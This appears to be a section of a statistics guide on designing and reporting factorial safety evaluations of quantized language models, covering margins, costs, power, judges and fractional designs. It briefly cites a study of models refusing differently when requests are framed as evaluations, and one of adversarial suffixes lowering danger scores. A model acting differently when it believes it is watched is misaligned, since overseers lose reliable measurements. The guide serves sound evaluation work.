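The meaning of an equivalence test's result depends on its margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 pp. All 12 models tested for equivalence passed, although McNemar's test detected differences of up to 4.8 pp in four of them. A 10 pp margin would be far too wide for harmful compliance, since it would allow a rate to rise from 2% to nearly 12%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 pp in advance because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 pp, and repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 pp.

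Scores on individual requests can change even when the averages are equivalent. In a separate experiment, Leong tested whether adding an adversarial suffix to harmful prompts changed the danger scores that 20 language models gave them. The equivalence margin was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a shift of that size would leave the average score above the alarm threshold of 0.5. Sixteen models passed, but in 6% of all prompt–model pairs, the suffix lowered the score from above the threshold to below it.

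In a factorial study, the claim must also specify where it applies. If quantization adds 0 pp in English and 4 pp in Korean, the average of 2 pp could pass a 3 pp margin given enough data, even though the increase in Korean exceeds it. To support a claim that it is no worse in either language, a build must pass in both. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because failing either one defeats the claim. The same method can support the assumption behind a fractional design, by testing whether an interaction is smaller than a stated margin.

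### Registering interactions in advance

A team can avoid much of the multiplicity problem by naming its main hypotheses before it collects data. If it registers only two interactions in the running example, bit-width with language and bit-width with calibration data, Holm's first threshold is 0.025 instead of 0.0033. The team can still report the other eight interactions as exploratory.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) chose in advance to test one interaction, namely whether presenting a request as part of an evaluation affects an instruction-trained model differently from its comparison model. For refusals, the interaction was 0.67 in log-odds (95% interval 0.39 to 0.94). Because the test was planned, readers don't have to wonder how many other interactions the researchers tried. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because it relies on an approximation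 that understates uncertainty in small samples, and the pilot had only 20 items.

Besides naming the interaction, the registration should state the scale, the convention for the size of an interaction, the margin for equivalence, the random effects, and how the analysis will treat incoherent replies and failed builds, because the earlier examples show that such choices can change the answer. For bit-width and language, it might specify the difference between the Korean and English rises in percentage points, averaged over requests. It might count incoherent replies as not harmful in the main analysis and as harmful in a second one.

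Leong registered 3,600 runs but carried out 800. He dropped one setting because the data were too short for it, and replaced one of the classifiers. The paper lists these changes and describes several undersized follow-up experiments as exploratory, so readers can distinguish tests of a prediction from the results that suggested it.

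## Planning a five-factor study within a budget

Before a team registers its tests, it has to know how many builds, replies and judgments it can pay for. In the running example, the two bit-width levels are both quantized (8 and 4 bits), and every build answers the same 400 harmful requests in English and Korean. The table compares the full design with the 16-cell half-fraction (E = ABCD).

| Layer | Factors that multiply it | Full design | Half-fraction |
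|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Bit-width, calibration data, model size | 8 | 8 |
| Sets of replies | The same three and language | 16 | 16 |
| Replies | 400 per set | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Sets of judgments | All five | 32 | 16 |
| Judgments | 400 per set | 12,800 | 6,400 |

The half-fraction has half the cells but takes much more than half the work, because it saves only 6,400 judgments. Its 16 cells include every combination of the first four factors, so the team must still make all eight builds and collect all 6,400 replies. The drawbacks are that no reply gets a label from both judges and that each two-factor interaction can't be estimated separately from a three-factor one.

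The two original models, which serve as controls, add 1,600 replies and 3,200 judgments to the full design but no quantization.

### What one version costs

Suppose the two models have 7 and 13 billion parameters. *OSAQ* (2026), a paper on quantization, reports that GPTQ took 22 minutes to quantize the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for the 13-billion-parameter one, on a single A100 processor. Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* lists that processor at about $2.69 an hour. If 8-bit builds take as long as 4-bit ones, the eight builds take about four hours in total and cost $11. If the larger model had 70 billion parameters instead, its four builds would take four hours each and cost $43 in total.

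Replies are cheaper still if the software handles many requests at once. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 processor produced 13,392 tokens per second with the program vLLM, but only 24 with another program that handled one request at a time. If replies average 400 tokens and the larger model runs half as fast, generating all 6,400 replies with vLLM takes five minutes and costs $0.34 at Modal's price of about $4.29 an hour. Loading the builds costs more, about $2.90 at five minutes each. Generating the same replies one request at a time would take 44 hours and cost $190.

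Quantized builds can be slower than 16-bit ones. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), an 8-bit build of a 27-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as long per record as the 16-bit version in the same program. Speed can also differ between quantized formats. Jiang and colleagues needed an average of 2.4 hours to evaluate a GPTQ build and 27 minutes for an AWQ build, so a team should time one build of each format before it sets the budget.

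Claude Sonnet 5.5 can judge the responses, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens in batch mode. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Sol at the same rates, which are half its standard price. At these rates, a judgment that takes 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs $0.0015. The last row of the table assumes a person needs two minutes per label and earns $30 an hour.

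| Layer | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 8 | $11 |
| Replies, including loading | 6,400 | $3 |
| Judgments | 12,800 | $19 |
| Human labels to check the judges | 800 | $800 |

The half-fraction would save about $10 of this. With the companies' cheapest current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, all 12,800 judgments would cost about $1, and the half-fraction would save 50 cents, which isn't worth the aliasing. If two groups of human annotators replaced the two judges at $1 a label, the half-fraction would save $6,400, and the aliasing might be worth accepting.

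A team should therefore cross cheap factors fully and use a fractional design only for the expensive ones. Language and judge are cheap here, so the full design is better. Costs vary by study, and language may be expensive for a team that pays for professional translation.

These prices are only a guide. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reserved H100s at $4.72 to $5.19 an hour, and Modal charges three times its base price for runs it agrees not to interrupt. Staff time and failed attempts can easily cost more than the planned runs. Small budgets are still realistic. *QAM-W* (2026), which introduces a new quantization method, reports about 20 A100-hours for the whole study, costing about $34. Jiang and colleagues estimate 3,000 hours on a different processor, including preliminary experiments.

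### How large an effect the study can detect

Start with a 2 × 2 comparison of bit-width and language, with 400 different prompts in each cell and a refusal rate near 80%. A single reply has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its standard deviation s is 0.4. With N = 1,600 replies in total, the standard errors are

main effect: 2s/√N = 0.8/40 = 2 pp

difference of differences: 4s/√N = 1.6/40 = 4 pp.

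The full interaction, a difference of differences, has twice the standard error of a main effect because it combines four averages of N/4 replies each instead of two of N/2.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above this threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. This design therefore has 80% power to detect a main effect of 5.6 pp or an interaction of 11.2 pp.

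Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives the number of replies needed:

main effect of size m: N = (5.6s/m)²

interaction of size d: N = (11.2s/d)².

If the interaction is half the size of the main effect (d = m/2), the second formula becomes (22.4s/m)², which is 16 times the first. The doubled standard error multiplies the required number of replies by four, and the halved effect multiplies it by four again. Detecting a main effect of 5.6 percentage points takes 1,600 replies, while detecting an interaction of 2.8 points takes 25,600.

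The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) made this rule well known and checked the doubled standard error by simulation. It also shows that a study sized to have 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. When such an interaction reaches significance, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

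The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. A follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), calculates that an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the data, and one twice as large needs no extra data. In the invented eight-cell example, 4-bit quantization had a main effect of 6.5 pp, and its effect differed by 8 pp between English and Korean. Detecting that difference takes about 2.6 times as many replies as detecting the main effect. Interactions in safety studies are often large, so 16 may be too pessimistic, but a team that plans for a smaller factor risks having too few replies to detect a small interaction.

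### Pairing and variation between builds

Using the same 400 prompts in all four cells lowers the standard errors. If results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6 between cells, every standard error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. The standard error falls from 2 to 1.3 pp for the main effect and from 4 to 2.5 pp for the interaction, so the design can detect a main effect of 3.5 pp and an interaction of 7.1 pp.

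Variation between builds, however, increases the standard error if the claim is about 4-bit quantization in general. Suppose the true refusal rates of builds made with the same settings have a standard deviation of 2 pp. With one build at each bit-width, the main effect's standard error rises from 1.3 to 3.1 pp, and the smallest detectable effect rises from 3.5 to 8.7 pp.

The five-factor design does better because it has four builds at each bit-width. The table gives the effects this design can detect with 80% power under the same assumptions, assuming also that the gap between a build's English and Korean rates has a standard deviation of 1 pp across builds.

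| | 8 builds, 400 prompts | 8 builds, 800 prompts | 16 builds, 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-width, main effect | 4.3 pp | 4.2 pp | 3.1 pp |
| Bit-width × language, full difference | 4.1 pp | 3.2 pp | 2.9 pp |
| Extra cost, without human labels | – | $20 | $34 |

Doubling the number of prompts barely makes the main effect easier to detect. It helps more with the interaction, because much of the variation between builds cancels out there. In the first column, the interaction is slightly easier to detect than the main effect, so the factor of 16 does not apply to designs in which several builds answer the same prompts.

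A second build of every kind costs $34, improves both estimates, and makes it possible to measure the variation between builds. The multiplier of 2.8 is somewhat too low with either one or two builds of each kind, because it treats the standard error as known. With only nine degrees of freedom for build variation, a multiplier slightly above 3 would be safer.

### Six factors that each need new builds

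Fractional designs become useful when more factors require a new build. Suppose the team adds quantization method (GPTQ or another method that uses calibration text), pruning and fine-tuning. Six factors now change the build, so a full factorial needs 64 builds. Minitab's *available 2 level factorial designs* lists resolution VI for six factors in 32 runs and resolution IV in 16. With eight runs, the resolution drops to III. The last column of the table includes only variation between builds, again with a standard deviation of 2 pp.

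| Builds | Resolution | What the team can no longer separate | Standard error of a main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Full | Nothing | 0.5 pp |
| 32 | VI | Three-factor interactions, which form ten pairs | 0.7 pp |
| 16 | IV | Two-factor interactions, which form seven groups | 1.0 pp |

The 32-build design loses little, because each two-factor interaction shares its estimate only with a four-factor one. The 16-build design loses much more. One way to build it is to write out a full factorial in bit-width, calibration data, model size and quantization method. The column for pruning is then the product of bit-width, calibration and size, and the column for fine-tuning is the product of calibration, size and method. Main effects share estimates with three-factor interactions, and the two-factor interactions form these groups:

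| Interaction | Shares its estimate with |
|---|---|
| Bit-width × calibration | Size × pruning |
| Bit-width × size | Calibration × pruning |
| Bit-width × method | Pruning × fine-tuning |
| Bit-width × fine-tuning | Method × pruning |
| Bit-width × pruning | Calibration × size; method × fine-tuning |
| Calibration × method | Size × fine-tuning |
| Calibration × fine-tuning | Size × method |

Language and judge stay fully crossed, so every build answers in both languages and both judges label every reply. This limits confounding of their interactions. Even with 16 builds, for example, the bit-width × language interaction is confounded only with interactions of four or more factors.

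The savings from running the 16-build design instead of all 64 builds depend on the quantization methods. Jiang and colleagues put the time for a 2-bit build of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 45 minutes with GPTQ and 6 to 24 hours with AQLM. If AQLM were the second method and took as long at 4 and 8 bits, its 32 builds in the 64-build design would take 192 to 768 hours, compared with 48 to 192 hours for its 8 builds in the 16-build design. At Modal's A100 price, the smaller design would save roughly $400 to $1,550, and more with a larger model.

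Because fine-tuning comes before quantization, the team could also save on training by fine-tuning each model once and reusing the result in many builds. But those builds would all share one training run, so remaking the quantized versions would not show how much a second run would differ. To measure that, the team needs at least two training runs per model.

### A pilot to measure noise and check the judges

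The figures above depend on guesses about noise, which a pilot can replace with measurements. The team picks one cell, such as the smaller model at 4 bits with generic text, and builds it six times with fresh calibration samples. Each build costs about $1, so the team can afford six rather than three, which makes the estimate of the standard deviation much more precise. Its 95% interval runs between about 0.6 and 2.5 times the estimate with six builds, compared with about 0.5 and 6 times with three.

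All six builds answer the 400 prompts in both languages. Under the earlier assumptions, chance variation in the replies contributes a standard deviation of about 0.9 pp, so an observed standard deviation of 2.2 pp corresponds to a true one of 2.0 pp. If the true figure is at least 2 pp, the team makes two builds per combination in the main study. The team also reruns one build after restarting the program and with a different batch size, two of the sources of drift that *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* examines. If the rate moves by more than 1 pp, the team should find the cause before continuing.

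The pilot should also include the 800 human labels, 200 for each combination of bit-width and language, which requires adding a few 8-bit builds. Harmful replies are scarce, so half of each 200 should come from replies that at least one judge flagged, and the analysis should reweight the results to the original proportions.

The most important property of a judge for estimating the effect of bit-width is equal accuracy on 8-bit and 4-bit replies. With harmful compliance near 20%, a gap of 0.1 in sensitivity between the two creates a false difference in measured compliance of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points. The same gap in specificity creates a false difference of 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 points, because safe replies are four times as common. A reasonable rule is to replace a judge, or correct its labels, if the false difference could exceed half the smallest effect the team wants to detect.

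### Screening, and separating the aliases

The main study of six build factors can begin with the 16-build fraction, which gives 12,800 replies and 25,600 judgments. The team uses this first stage to discard factors that clearly do no harm. As in an equivalence test, the team sets the smallest harm that matters, say 3 pp, and drops a factor only if the 95% intervals for its main effect and interactions rule out that much harm. With a standard error of 1.1 pp, an estimated rise of 0.5 pp has an upper limit of 2.7 pp, which is below the threshold, but a rise of 1.5 pp has an upper limit of 3.7 pp, so the team would keep that factor.

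Walwyn and colleagues report that the medical screening trial ENACT was designed to have 90% power to detect main effects of 0.3 standard deviations. At a refusal rate near 80%, an effect of that size is 12 percentage points, and a safety study needs to detect much smaller effects. A team that borrows a conventional effect size from another field should convert it to percentage points before using it.

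Suppose the screening finds a large effect in the group that contains bit-width × calibration and size × pruning. Testing more configurations is worthwhile if the two interactions call for different fixes, and here they do. The first suggests changing the calibration text of 4-bit builds, and the second suggests not pruning the small model. Collecting more replies from the same 16 builds would not separate the two. The team needs either a complementary set of configurations or a few targeted ones, as *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* points out.

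To fold over the design, the team should reverse only bit-width, repeating each 8-bit build at 4 bits and each 4-bit build at 8 bits. These 16 additional builds separate all the two-factor interactions that involve bit-width from the others. The usual fold-over, which reverses every sign, would only repeat the 16 combinations the team already has, because every word in the defining relation has four letters and the reversed signs cancel.

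A smaller study could hold the other four factors fixed and cross only bit-width with calibration. It would take three new builds, because the fraction already includes one of the four combinations. But with a standard deviation of 2 pp between builds, build variation alone gives the difference of differences a standard error of 4 pp, so this study can confirm only a very large interaction. In the 32-build version, build variation contributes a standard error of 1.4 pp.

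### Confirmation on new prompts and a new model

When an effect stands out among many, its estimated size is probably too large, so the team should plan the confirmation study to detect an effect about half that size. If screening suggested that the 4-bit rise is 6 pp larger in Korean, the confirmation study should be able to detect a 3 pp difference. Under the earlier assumptions, eight new builds at each bit-width and 400 new prompts are just enough.

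The prompts must be new because the team used the old ones to choose which effect to test. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta used the same validation text for preliminary tuning and the final comparison, and so calls the figures development results.

The team registers the predicted direction of the effect, then runs the test on the original model and on a model from another family. If the 95% interval excludes zero in that direction on both models, the team can report an effect that holds in two families. If it does so only on the original model, the claim should name that model. This result does not prove that the families differ, which would require a test of the difference between them. If neither interval excludes zero in the predicted direction, the team should report the screening result as unconfirmed.

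The team should also run the exact configuration it plans to release if the fraction left it out. Sengupta points out that the study never ran the model with only the other four changes, so the attention gate's small average effect doesn't show whether removing the gate from the five-change model would help.

### What to publish

Readers need the design matrix, with one row for each build and one column for each factor, so they can count the runs in each pair of levels. They also need the alias table in words, because a generator such as E = ABCD doesn't readily show what else could explain a result. The team should report each repeated build separately, as Sengupta did with both training seeds.

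Results should appear cell by cell, as counts. These two rows are invented:

| Build | Bits | Calibration | Size | Language | Judge | Harmful | Safe | Incoherent | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7a | 4 | Generic | Smaller | Korean | First | 104 | 262 | 28 | 6 |
| 7b | 4 | Generic | Smaller | Korean | First | 0 | 3 | 397 | 0 |

A reader can use such counts to recalculate any effect in log-odds, with other weights for the languages or with another rule for incoherent replies. Paired tests also require each prompt's label from every build, so the team should release those labels even if it withholds the harmful replies. The same file should include the versions of the judges, their prompts and the program that ran the models.

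Build 7b failed but should stay in the table, because leaving it out without comment would hide that one of the two builds was unusable. Its harmful-compliance rate is 0%, so including it in the average would make 4-bit quantization look safer. The team can exclude it from the main analysis under a rule fixed in advance and report how the estimates change when it is included.

Faults the team repaired are also worth reporting. Sengupta describes a software error that gave the model information about the next token and produced an impressively low loss. Tests on smaller versions of the model had missed it. Sengupta also asks readers to count the 32 main runs separately from the tuning runs and extra repeats, to see how much searching came before the published comparison.
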